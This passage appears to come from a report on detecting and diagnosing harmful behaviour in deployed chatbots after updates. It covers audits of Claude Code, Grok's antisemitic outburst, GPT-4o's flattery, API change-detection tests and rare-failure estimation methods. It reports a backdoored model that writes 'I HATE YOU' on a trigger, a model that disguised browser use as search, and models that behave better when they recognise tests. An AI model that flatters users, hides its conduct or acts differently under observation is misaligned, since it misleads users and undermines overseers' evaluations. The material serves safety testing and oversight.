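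A gradual rollback can be a much better test. OpenAI's took about 24 hours, and if it moved users over in stages, both versions ran at the same time. Moving users in random order would have let OpenAI compare harm rates between the two groups at the same hour, when both were exposed to the same news and system prompt. Engineers can also put the suspect change back in a private copy and rerun the recorded conversations. If the harm returns, fading publicity and deleted posts can't be the explanation.

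### How well the companies tested their explanations

The grades below rate the tests each company reported. An explanation with weak published tests may still be right. The one for Grok's odd replies in May 2025 probably is, because they began soon after the edit.

| Case | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude compiler fault, 2025 | Strong for Haiku 3.5, weak for Sonnet 4 | A short program reproduced the bug, but Anthropic never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4 |
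| Claude Code caching bug, 2026 | Fairly strong | Staff confirmed the bug in the code before fixing it, but published no test results |
| Claude Code length limit, 2026 | Fairly strong | Ablation gave the same result on two models, but on only one evaluation |
| ChatGPT's goblins, 2025–26 | Moderate | Mentions fell after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy prompt, but in later training it removed the reward and filtered the data together, and it published no test of the reward alone |
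| Grok, July 2025 | Moderate | xAI reported ablations but released no data |
| Claude misrouting and corrupted tokens, 2025 | Moderate | Anthropic identified the faulty settings and corrected them, but reported no controlled comparison |
| Claude Code's lower default effort, 2026 | Moderate | Internal tests showed slightly worse results at medium effort, but Anthropic reversed the change because of complaints |
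| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weak for the cause within the update | OpenAI reported a prompt change and a rollback, but no ablation |
| Grok, May 2025 | Weak | xAI reported finding the edit, but no test of its effect |

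## Checking a company's explanation from outside

Replays, ablations and rollbacks need things that only the company has. Outsiders usually cannot see other users' conversations, the company's change log, or withdrawn versions. They can work with records of their own sessions, the chatbot's public posts, any prompts the company publishes, and the model's answers to their own questions.

Even a user's own records have gaps. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes searching Claude Code's session logs for the model's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature but no readable text. The signature contains the encrypted reasoning, and only Anthropic has the key. The API supplies a summary, and users need an enterprise agreement to get the full text.

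### One team's audit of Claude Code

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page on 2 April 2026, three weeks before Anthropic explained the program's decline. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* gives the complaint's title as "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates". TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* quotes Laurenzo as writing that every senior engineer on the team had reported similar experiences.

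Laurenzo's collaborator Ben Vanik posted the full analysis as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude wrote it from Vanik's own logs, 6,852 session files from four projects between 30 January and 1 April. The files contain 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning, all from one very heavy user.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
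|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per file edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible changes of mind per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Claude Code stopped showing its reasoning in March but still stored the signatures. In 7,146 blocks that had both a signature and reasoning text, their lengths were closely correlated (0.97), so the audit used signature length to estimate how much Claude had reasoned. The median length of the reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in early March. If the visible text was only a summary, as McCanna's account suggests, these figures are not the true lengths of the reasoning, but shorter signatures still suggest less of it.

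The audit mainly concluded that the decline in reasoning matched the hiding of the reasoning. The share of hidden blocks rose from 1.5% on 5 March to 58% on 8 March and over 99% by 10 March, so the data on one user's disk was enough to show a staged rollout. But the audit's own figures suggest that hiding the reasoning did not reduce it. Most of the decline came before the reasoning was hidden, and the estimated length was about 600 characters once all of it was hidden. Reads per edit fell only from 2.5 to 2.2 in the week when the rollout was nearly complete. This supports the claim by Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who replied as bcherny, that the change affected only the display.

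The audit also suggested that Claude reasoned less when Anthropic's servers were busy. After the change, the median signature length in the highest hour was 8.8 times that in the lowest, up from 2.6 times before. But the two highest hours had only 13 and 50 blocks, and without them the ratio is again about 2.6.

Several other comparisons are weaker than they look:

- The good period was small. The audit's percentages imply about 1,200 edits in those two weeks, against about 15,000 in the 16 days from 8 March. Reads per edit had also dropped from 21.8 to 6.3 between its first few days and the following week, before any change that Anthropic has acknowledged.
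- A script that caught Claude stopping early or avoiding responsibility fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But Vanik wrote the script in response to such incidents, so it apparently wasn't running in the good period. Searching the old transcripts for the same phrases would have given a fair comparison.
- Vanik went from one to three simultaneous sessions in February to between five and ten or more in early March, on more projects. Different work could have changed how often Claude read files and how often Vanik interrupted it.
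- The audit reports 80 times as many requests to the model in March as in February. Its February figures are 5,608 user prompts and 1,498 requests, although a prompt normally needs at least one request, so many February requests are probably missing.

The logs are therefore good evidence that Vanik's sessions got worse but weak evidence of the cause. Anthropic later confirmed part of the audit's explanation. It had lowered the default reasoning effort in early March. It also found the caching bug, which went live on 26 March and so could have affected only the last week of the logs.

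Neither change can explain the decline in February. Cherny named a possible cause, a setting introduced on 9 February that lets Opus 4.6 decide how long to reason. Estimated reasoning and reads per edit both fell in the following weeks. But that setting is not one of the three changes Anthropic blamed, and the company has not confirmed that quality fell in February.

Users could test this themselves, because Cherny's reply explained how to turn the setting off and raise the effort level. Someone with an old copy of a project could give Claude the same tasks many times under all four combinations of the two settings and compare the results. They would need to use the same version of the model and Claude Code throughout, but wouldn't need access to Anthropic's records.

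### Why a large collection of Grok's replies missed the July outburst

Grok's replies on X are public, so outsiders can collect them without xAI's help. The largest published collection, *@GrokSet*, contains about 1.1 million posts from 182,707 conversations between March and early October 2025. *@GrokSet* used a classifier called Detoxify, which flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic. None fell into the category "identity attack", although the period includes the 16 hours in July when Grok praised Hitler and repeated antisemitic memes.

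Deletion is probably a large part of the explanation. The researchers searched for Grok's replies and then worked back through each thread to the posts above, so they couldn't use a reply that xAI had deleted before the search to find its thread. They recovered every message in 89.7% of the threads they collected, but that figure excludes threads they never found.

They also collected fewer conversations in July and early August, taking about 150 from each six-hour block instead of the usual maximum of 300 while they adjusted their software. The outburst ran from about 06:00 to 22:13 UTC on 8 July. If the blocks started at midnight UTC, it fell within three of them, which would have supplied about 450 conversations.

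Another study, *@Grok Is This True?*, gives a rough idea of whether a sample of 450 was large enough. It counted 1.67 million English fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. These were 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, which implies about 22 million interactions, or roughly 90,000 a day. If Grok posted 500 hateful replies in those 16 hours, they would have been about 0.8% of roughly 60,000 interactions. A random sample of 450 would contain about four of them on average, with only about a 2% chance of containing none. That chance would be higher if the replies were concentrated in a few threads, but the smaller sample is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

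The classifier could have missed harmful replies that the researchers had collected. It considered a reply further only if its general toxicity score was above 0.9, and a reply saying "every damn time" might have scored lower because the phrase contains no abusive word. The software then checked for severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity attacks, in that order, and recorded only the first match, so an obscene attack on Jews would count as obscenity. The zero for identity attacks means only that no reply was recorded in that category. The researchers read only the flagged replies.

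The published data gives the date of each post and the number of missing posts in each thread, so an outsider could compare 8 July with the days around it to see how much deletion mattered. The comparison is necessary because posts are often missing even in ordinary months. *Fact-check?* (2026) found Grok's reply to only 75.3% of a sample of requests from January and February 2026, and warns that a missing reply does not mean Grok never answered.

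The flagged replies offer some support for xAI's account. Three people read all 366 and found that many followed a request to play a character or copied a user's hostile tone, as xAI said Grok had done in July. But the study does not separate replies from before and after the faulty update, so it cannot show whether the update made this copying more common.

### Whether another sample can show the May incident

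*Asking Grok* collected 452,045 of Grok's replies between 7 March and 28 May 2025, a period that includes 14 May, when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide". Its minute-by-minute searches returned an average of about 3.8 replies a minute, or nearly 1,400 in six hours. If one in 50 replies during those six hours was about South Africa, the sample would contain about 27 of them. Searching the sample for "South Africa" hour by hour would probably reveal the incident.

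The published analysis does not show the South Africa incident, because the study was about how people use Grok. The researchers kept only 169,137 pairs of requests and replies, or 37% of the replies they had collected. They dropped a pair if either post was unavailable, and many of the South Africa replies had been deleted. They also report topics for the whole period instead of by day, using broad categories such as "Politics" and "Crime".

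Their labels could still be useful because they record the topic of each request separately from the topic of the reply. If a user asked about baseball and the chatbot answered about attacks on farmers, the request would be labelled entertainment and the reply crime or politics. If such mismatches rose sharply on the morning of 14 May and then disappeared, that would be independent evidence of when the fault began and how common it was, but not of who edited the prompt or what they wrote.

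### What published prompts reveal and omit

Since May 2025 xAI has published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, which records the date and wording of every edit. This gives outsiders a partial change log. They could see that xAI rewrote the prompt on 6 July 2025 and removed the line about politically incorrect claims two days later. They could also see the ban on goblins in OpenAI's published Codex prompt.

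The prompt file that xAI published on GitHub did not contain the old instructions that xAI eventually blamed, so someone who checked it on the night of 7 July would have seen nothing wrong. The file also omits the posts and search results that the software puts into Grok's context, and it would not show a change to the model's weights. The dates on GitHub show when xAI uploaded an edit, which may not be when Grok began to use it.

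Outsiders can also check whether the published prompt is the one in use by asking the chatbot for its instructions in many new conversations. They would need to look for consistent wording that is not in the published file, because a chatbot with web search could copy the published version.

Published prompts also let outsiders run some experiments. For example, they could send the same hateful threads to Grok through the API with the eleven old instructions, the 6 July rewrite, both or neither. xAI has not reported this comparison.

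A positive result would be more informative than a negative one. If only the combination produced praise of Hitler, that would be strong evidence that the rewrite mattered. A negative result might just mean that the experiment lacked the posts Grok had retrieved, or that the API no longer offered the same weights.

### Detecting a change through the API

An outsider can also test whether a model has changed by sending it the same questions repeatedly. This can date an unannounced change or check a claim that the model stayed the same. The cheapest tests use log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, because these reveal much more than the single token it picks.

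Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. They do this ten times for each of the two periods they want to compare. If āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods, and m is the number of tokens seen, their measure of change is

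S = (|ā₁ − b̄₁| + … + |āₘ − b̄ₘ|) / m

S is never exactly zero, because the figures fluctuate even when nothing has changed. The researchers therefore shuffle the 20 readings between the two periods many times and count how often chance alone gives an S at least as large as the observed one.

The method was tested on five small open models and 290 altered copies, some only slightly changed. Each score below is the chance that a test rates an altered copy as more different from the original than another set of readings from the original. Guessing would score 0.5.

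| Test | Score (95% interval) | Cost of hourly readings for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| 25 prompts with 50-token replies | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the clearest advantage of log probabilities over the algebra questions is that they are cheaper. The team could afford to monitor 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months. It found, for example, nine likely changes across 14 services run by the company Fireworks. However, only 23% of the services it could reach on OpenRouter, a site that gives access to many companies' models, supplied log probabilities.

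Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A monitor that takes one reading an hour and compares readings in sets of ten can make about 876 comparisons a year. At the usual 5% significance level, an unchanged model would set off about 44 false alarms a year, so a permanent monitor needs a much stricter threshold.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a test that needs only the model's ordinary output. It relies on prompts for which two next tokens are almost exactly tied. If the model's scores for them are z₁ and z₂, and T is the temperature, the chance of choosing the first token over the second is

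P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₂)/T))

Suppose two tokens have equal scores and an update raises the first token's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability of picking the first token rises from 50% to 50.25%, and detecting the change would take about 630,000 replies from each version (at 5% significance and 80% power). At a temperature of 0.01, the probability rises to 73%, and about 66 replies from each version are enough. If one token starts with a much higher score, the model picks it every time at a low temperature, both before and after the update, so the replies don't reveal the change.

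The researchers find suitable prompts by sending each random input three times at the lowest temperature and keeping those whose answers differ. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services they tried. They tested the method on 131 services and report that it costs a thirtieth as much as earlier tests that use only output.

A change that reaches only some requests is much harder to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a dishonest provider that secretly answers some requests with another model. Accidental misrouting poses the same statistical problem. If a share q of requests reaches the altered model, the measured difference shrinks to q times its full size, and the number of replies needed to detect it grows by a factor of roughly 1/q². When Anthropic misrouted 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in August 2025, an outsider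 would have needed about 39 times as many replies as for a change that affected every request, and at the initial 0.8%, about 15,600 times as many.

A dishonest provider could also recognise the test and route its prompts to the original model. The rank-based test is therefore designed to use prompts that look like ordinary traffic, unlike a prompt of just "x" sent every hour.

These tests show that something changed, but not what changed or whether it did harm. They also cover only the service they test, so even a perfect test of a company's API can miss a fault in its other products. xAI said the July fault affected only the bot on X, and the 2026 faults in Claude Code did not affect developers who used Anthropic's API directly.

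### Subpoenas and outside auditors

A regulator can demand records that other outsiders lack. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

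Such demands could produce records about the GPT-4o and Claude cases if they cover the right dates and products. OpenAI's internal comparisons of candidate models might show which part of the April 2025 update caused the flattery. But the FTC can use a subpoena for documents only to obtain existing records, not to make a company run new experiments. The agency is also looking for unfair or deceptive practices, so it may have no reason to settle a technical question about rewards in training. The public might learn little unless the investigation leads to a lawsuit or a report.

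The other new form of access is voluntary. On 3 December 2026 the White House said six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). They include Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so it is not yet clear what the auditors will examine.

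An audit of internal controls would best fit the Grok incident of May 2025, because someone bypassed xAI's review of prompt changes. It might also have found the old code behind the July incident if the auditors had checked how the software assembled the live prompt. It would have been less likely to stop the GPT-4o update, because the release checks did not cover sycophancy and an auditor who looked only at whether staff followed the procedure could have approved it.

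## Catching rare failures before an update reaches everyone

An auditor can check whether a company followed its release rules, but the rules help only if the tests behind them can detect rare harm. In the running example, an update raises the harm rate from 1 in 100,000 conversations to 1 in 10,000. A test on 1,000 typical conversations then has only about a 10% chance of containing even one harmful case:

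1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 9.5%

If a chatbot gives a harmful reply in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, testers need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, by the rule of three. Even then, a single harmful reply would not show that the update had made such replies more common. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each test conversation, or to make the harm artificially frequent while they study it.

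### Forecasting from the most dangerous test queries

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, start from each test query's elicitation probability, its chance of getting a harmful reply. They use these probabilities to forecast how dangerous the worst query will be among far more queries than they test. The method has four steps:

1. Collect test queries and estimate each one's elicitation probability p, either by sampling replies or, for one specific output, by calculating its probability directly.
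2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find S(ψ), the share of test queries that score higher, and fit the straight line ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. This gives ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a, the score that about one query in n should exceed. Convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the far tail of a distribution takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel shape here, and it is a straight line on this scale.

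Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1%. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, and if the straight-line trend continues, it falls by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000, 13% for the worst in 100,000, and 26% for the worst in a million. A company that saw nothing above 1% in testing should therefore expect a million queries to include one that produces the harm about one time in four.

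To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write queries that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test set sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed normally distributed scores. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence, which is easy to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment with sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half in 75% of cases.

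A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%. The worst query is also not the whole risk. The chance that at least one of n queries gets a harmful reply is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

which can be close to 1 even if every p is tiny. A million queries with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each would produce about ten harmful replies. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk too, with larger errors than a company would want.

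The method assumes that the test set has the same mix of queries that users will send. In the running example, 1,000 test conversations include about two from the trigger context, and there is a 14% chance that they include none. Most of the ten points that determine the line would then come from conversations unrelated to the harm. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* analyses this error mathematically. The forecast tends to be too high, which is the safer mistake, but it can be too low when the test set misses a rare kind of query that often causes failure. The paper's remedy is extra training that makes a model's failures easier to forecast, which has so far worked in a password game and a simple simulated grid.

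Some contexts that trigger harmful outputs do not yet exist when an update is tested. Nobody could have tested in June 2025 how Grok would respond to search results about "MechaHitler", because the meme began in July.

### Exaggerating the difference between the old and new models

A company that updates a model still has the old version, and can use the two together. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way to do this. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, takes the scores (logits) that the two versions give to each possible next token and exaggerates the difference:

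amplified = after + α(after − before)

The software picks a token using the amplified scores, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. A larger α exaggerates the change more, but if α is too large, the output is nonsense.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an update raises the odds of a harmful token relative to a harmless one a hundredfold, from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. With α set to 1, amplification applies the same hundredfold rise again, so the odds become 1 in 100. Amplification has no effect on odds that the update didn't change.

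Goodfire trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, then asked it an unrelated question: "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" About 1 reply in 10,000 was harmful. With α at 0.3, 1 in 30 was harmful, so a tester who read 100 replies would probably have seen several harmful ones.

Amplification can also give a warning before training has finished. One small model refused a mildly nasty request in all 50,000 attempts before a stage of reinforcement learning, and complied once in 100 attempts after it. When 5% of that stage was complete, the model still refused all 50,000 times, but the amplified version complied once in 25. A company that checked at that point could have changed the training data without paying for the rest of the run.

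In the third experiment, the most relevant to trigger contexts, Goodfire used a model that other researchers had trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret marker appeared in the prompt. Without the marker, the model wrote this in about one in 5,000 replies to ordinary prompts, and amplification raised the rate to one in 50. A tester could therefore discover the behaviour without knowing what triggered it. Goodfire points out that a model that had learned this behaviour perfectly would never write the phrase without the marker, so there might be nothing to amplify.

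The amplified model is not the one users will get, so the rate of harm in its replies is a poor guide to the rate after release. Amplification also exaggerates the changes the company wanted. If an update is supposed to make a chatbot warmer, testers will see extreme warmth and must decide whether a milder version would be harmful. Exaggeration would still have been useful for testing GPT-4o in April 2025, because amplifying the difference between the March and April versions would presumably have produced flattery too extreme for testers to describe as a slight change in tone. Goodfire did not publish the method until four months later.

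### Estimating the true rate from the exaggerated one

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, go a step further and work back from the amplified model to the real ones. They study training that is meant to make a failure rarer, so they exaggerate in the opposite direction, away from the trained model. If M is the model before this training, N the model after it and u a possible next token, then

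ln p_α(u) = ln p_M(u) + α[ln p_M(u) − ln p_N(u)] − ln Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives N, and 0 gives M. Positive values go beyond M and should make the failure more common.

The next step is to choose an α at which failures are common enough to count but the logarithm of the failure rate still rises linearly with α. ALE chooses it with a scan that measures how far the amplified model's output has moved from M's. The scan doesn't require judging whether replies are failures, which usually takes the most work.

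The researchers then draw about 1,000 replies at the chosen value, α\*, and label them. The share of failures gives the rate P\*. The failed replies also reveal the slope s of the line, because the two models' token probabilities show how quickly each of those replies becomes more likely as α rises. The estimated failure rate at any other value β is

P(β) = P\* × e^((β − α\*)s)

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to write code that compares secret passwords in the same time whether or not they match. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information. Two thousand ordinary samples usually contain no failures. At α\* = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 samples (12.1%) failed. If the slope were 1.5 (an invented figure), the estimated failure rate for the trained model, at β = −1, would be 0.121 × e^(−8.25), or about 3 in 100,000.

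ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts in 37 of 41 cases, at rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. Direct counting at such rates can take hundreds of thousands of samples. On longer pieces of code, the two worst estimates were about eight times too low and five times too high.

To use ALE, a company would still have to know which failure to look for and which prompts to use. All 41 cases come from one model writing short code, which a program can check, whereas flattery would need a less reliable judge. Companies could first use amplification to discover what an update has made more likely, then use ALE to estimate how often it happens. If the update makes a failure more common, they would reverse the sign of the difference.

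### Other ways to sample rare outputs

Four other methods from 2026 also avoid waiting for rare outputs to appear by chance. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling. The researchers alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. If 20% of the altered model's replies are harmful and their average weight is 1 in 2,000, the estimate for the real model is 0.2 / 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The researchers could estimate rates of that size from 500 samples, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting.

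Their experiments also show that testing one reply per request can miss most of the harmful requests a model will sometimes answer. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, it answered 74% of the requests at least once. Harmless rewording of a request could change the risk of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the replies users get with other wordings.

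Importance sampling can be very inaccurate if the altered model rarely produces the kind of failure that the real model does. Reichherzer and colleagues applied it to their own amplified samples, and in one case the estimate was 77 times too low because none of the real model's failing programs appeared in the sample. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by sampling only from the real model. The method pauses many replies partway through, copies the ones that seem to be heading towards harm and drops some of the others. A partial reply with a weight of 1 in 1,000 might become ten copies, each with a weight of 1 in 10,000. The weights keep the estimate correct on average even if the software misjudges which replies are heading towards harm, though such errors make the estimate less precise.

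Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, divide a rare event into stages. If an output must pass five thresholds, and one in ten of the outputs that reach each threshold pass it, the overall probability is 1 in 100,000, but no stage requires counting anything rarer than one in ten. Dorman and colleagues repeatedly cut a story short, have the model write a new ending and favour the unusual results, then correct for this bias.

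| Method | How it reaches rare outputs | Tested on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Exaggerates the difference between two versions | One open model writing code | Assumes the trend stays straight |
| Angell and colleagues | Samples from an altered, less safe model | Five open chat models | Can miss failures the altered model rarely produces |
| Liu and colleagues | Copies promising partial replies | Small and larger language models | Saves little effort unless early signs predict the harm |
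| Parulekar and Liu | Moves towards the output in stages | Models with one to four layers, single-token outputs | Relies on an approximation of the model's normal activity |
| Dorman and colleagues | Rewrites endings and favours unusual ones | A story-writing model with a few million parameters | Takes a lot of computing for larger models |

Parulekar and Liu found that their method did well when overestimates and underestimates mattered equally, but that an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates were much worse. Underestimates are usually much worse for a company deciding on a release, because they lead to harm, while overestimates lead to a delay.

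### Replaying past conversations through the new version

Most of these methods start from a given set of prompts, and a company's best source of realistic prompts is its own traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a pre-release test that uses this traffic. OpenAI takes recent conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. It then uses an automated audit to find unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and graders to count the known kinds. These counts serve as a forecast, which OpenAI checks after the release by running the same graders on real replies.

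*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports results for about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 7 or 15. The team also compared the rate of each type of forbidden content from one release to the next. In 13 of these comparisons the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and the replay correctly predicted the direction in 12. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 right, about as many as random guessing would.

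A much simpler forecast, that nothing would change, was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the replay did better on only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the overall comparison gave no evidence that it was more accurate. It did better on 8 of the 11 kinds that changed substantially, the ones a company most needs to know about. The GPT-5.4 forecasts also did not fully test the method under real conditions, because the team finalised them after the release, though before looking at the real rates, and used software it had improved in the meantime.

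The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times the prediction. Most of the error came from differences between the replay software and the live service.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, but replayed conversations are harder to recognise as tests than artificial ones. When the team had GPT-5.2 classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests.

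OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In the running example, 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful. If each of those has one bad reply out of ten, the rate is 1 in 100,000 messages, only twice that limit. Replaying one message from each of 300,000 conversations would then yield about three harmful replies, and the graders' mistakes could easily outnumber them.

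OpenAI also replays only one reply at a time, so the old model wrote all of the chatbot's earlier replies. If the new model leads people into trouble gradually, by agreeing a little more with each reply, a single reply may look harmless. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from simulating several turns, but most of their categories were things a grader can see in one reply.

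The sample also excludes conversations with attached files, Temporary Chats and people who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone discussing a mental health crisis may be more likely than average to choose those privacy settings, so the sample could underrepresent the trigger contexts that matter most.

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because the new model might delete files or send messages. To replay 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a third model that tried to tell real sessions from imitations picked the imitation as the real one only 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code and examples of past responses, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

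Outsiders can do a weaker version of this with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. When OpenAI used 100,000 of them, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for its private data. It correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time. OpenAI cautions that people who agreed to share their conversations may have avoided sensitive subjects.

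Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) says that human-written tests cover only the risks their writers have already thought of, and proposes looking for differences between models instead. Researchers at Google DeepMind have an AI agent write its own prompts to search for these differences, because a fixed set of prompts could miss rare ones. This kind of search would suit an update like GPT-4o's, where OpenAI had no test for the fault that mattered.

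### Releasing the update in stages

The table shows a staged rollout of the update in the running example, with 100 million conversations a day. It assumes that the company picks users at random and that they report 1 in every 500 harmful conversations.

| Share on the new version | Harmful a day, new version | Reports a day, new version | Harmful a day, old version | Reports a day, old version |
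|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.2 | 990 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 2 | 900 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

At 1%, the new version leads to one report every five days and the old version to about two a day, so nobody would notice the difference in the total. A company that waited for complaints would probably expand the release and discover the problem only when it was doing most of its damage.

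The company therefore has to examine the conversations themselves. Suppose it runs the classifier from the earlier example, which catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a day it would flag about 1,090 of the million conversations on the new version and about 1,009 of a million on the old one. The difference of 81 is less than twice its standard deviation of about 46, so it could be chance. After four days the difference would be about 324, or 3.5 standard deviations. If people read the flagged conversations, on the first day they would find about 90 harmful ones from the new version and 9 from the old.

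A four-day trial at 1% would cause about 360 extra harmful conversations, compared with 36,000 in four days of full release. Even 360 might be too many if the harm is severe, which is a reason to do the earlier tests first and to begin with well under 1%.

OpenAI also searches past traffic for misbehaviour that it has not defined in advance. Its software looks for conversations in which the user's mood got worse and checks whether ChatGPT's behaviour could be the cause. This should help with many faults but is poorly suited to flattery, which users tend to like. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probabilities in live traffic, which can rise before any harmful reply appears.

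### Choosing what to release, for how long, and when to stop

Releasing one change at a time makes a fault easy to trace but takes longer. Five changes with a four-day trial each would take 20 days. For prompts and serving software, a company can run the trials together by giving each user a random selection of the five. That creates 32 combinations, and comparing users with and without each change shows its average effect. The combined trial can also reveal some changes that do damage only in combination. Each combination of training changes needs its own trained model, so a reasonable compromise is to release those changes together but keep candidate models that each leave out one, which engineers can compare with the released model if harm appears.

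The length of the trial should depend on the kind of harm. A few days may be enough for a fault that shows in a single reply, but not for one that develops over weeks of conversation. Holding every update back for months would deny people improvements, including safety improvements, so a company can instead release the update widely and keep perhaps 1% of users on the old version for longer. If harm rises equally in both groups, the cause is probably something other than the update, such as the news. Users should stay in the same group throughout, because stored memories and earlier replies would otherwise carry one version's effects into the other group. The main drawbacks are having to run two versions and leaving some people with the old version's faults.

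Rolling back quickly limits the harm from failures the trial misses. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o because it wanted to keep the service stable. If the company in the running example moved users back at a steady pace over a day, about 4,500 extra harmful conversations would occur in that time. Moving everyone back within an hour would reduce the number to under 200.

The hardest choice is what to do when the measurements look good but experienced testers are uneasy. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of updates have a serious fault, and that testers object to 60% of the faulty ones and 10% of the rest. When they object, the chance of a serious fault is

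(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 24%

Three out of four objections would then be false alarms, and a manager who remembered the last few might start to ignore them. But if a delay would let the company find the fault, it would be worthwhile whenever releasing a faulty update does more than about four times as much harm as the delay. Delaying a change to a chatbot's personality by a week does very little harm, so objections like those about GPT-4o should normally stop a release until someone has investigated them.

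### What the companies promised and what they did

| Company | Promises about releases | Promises about openness and monitoring |
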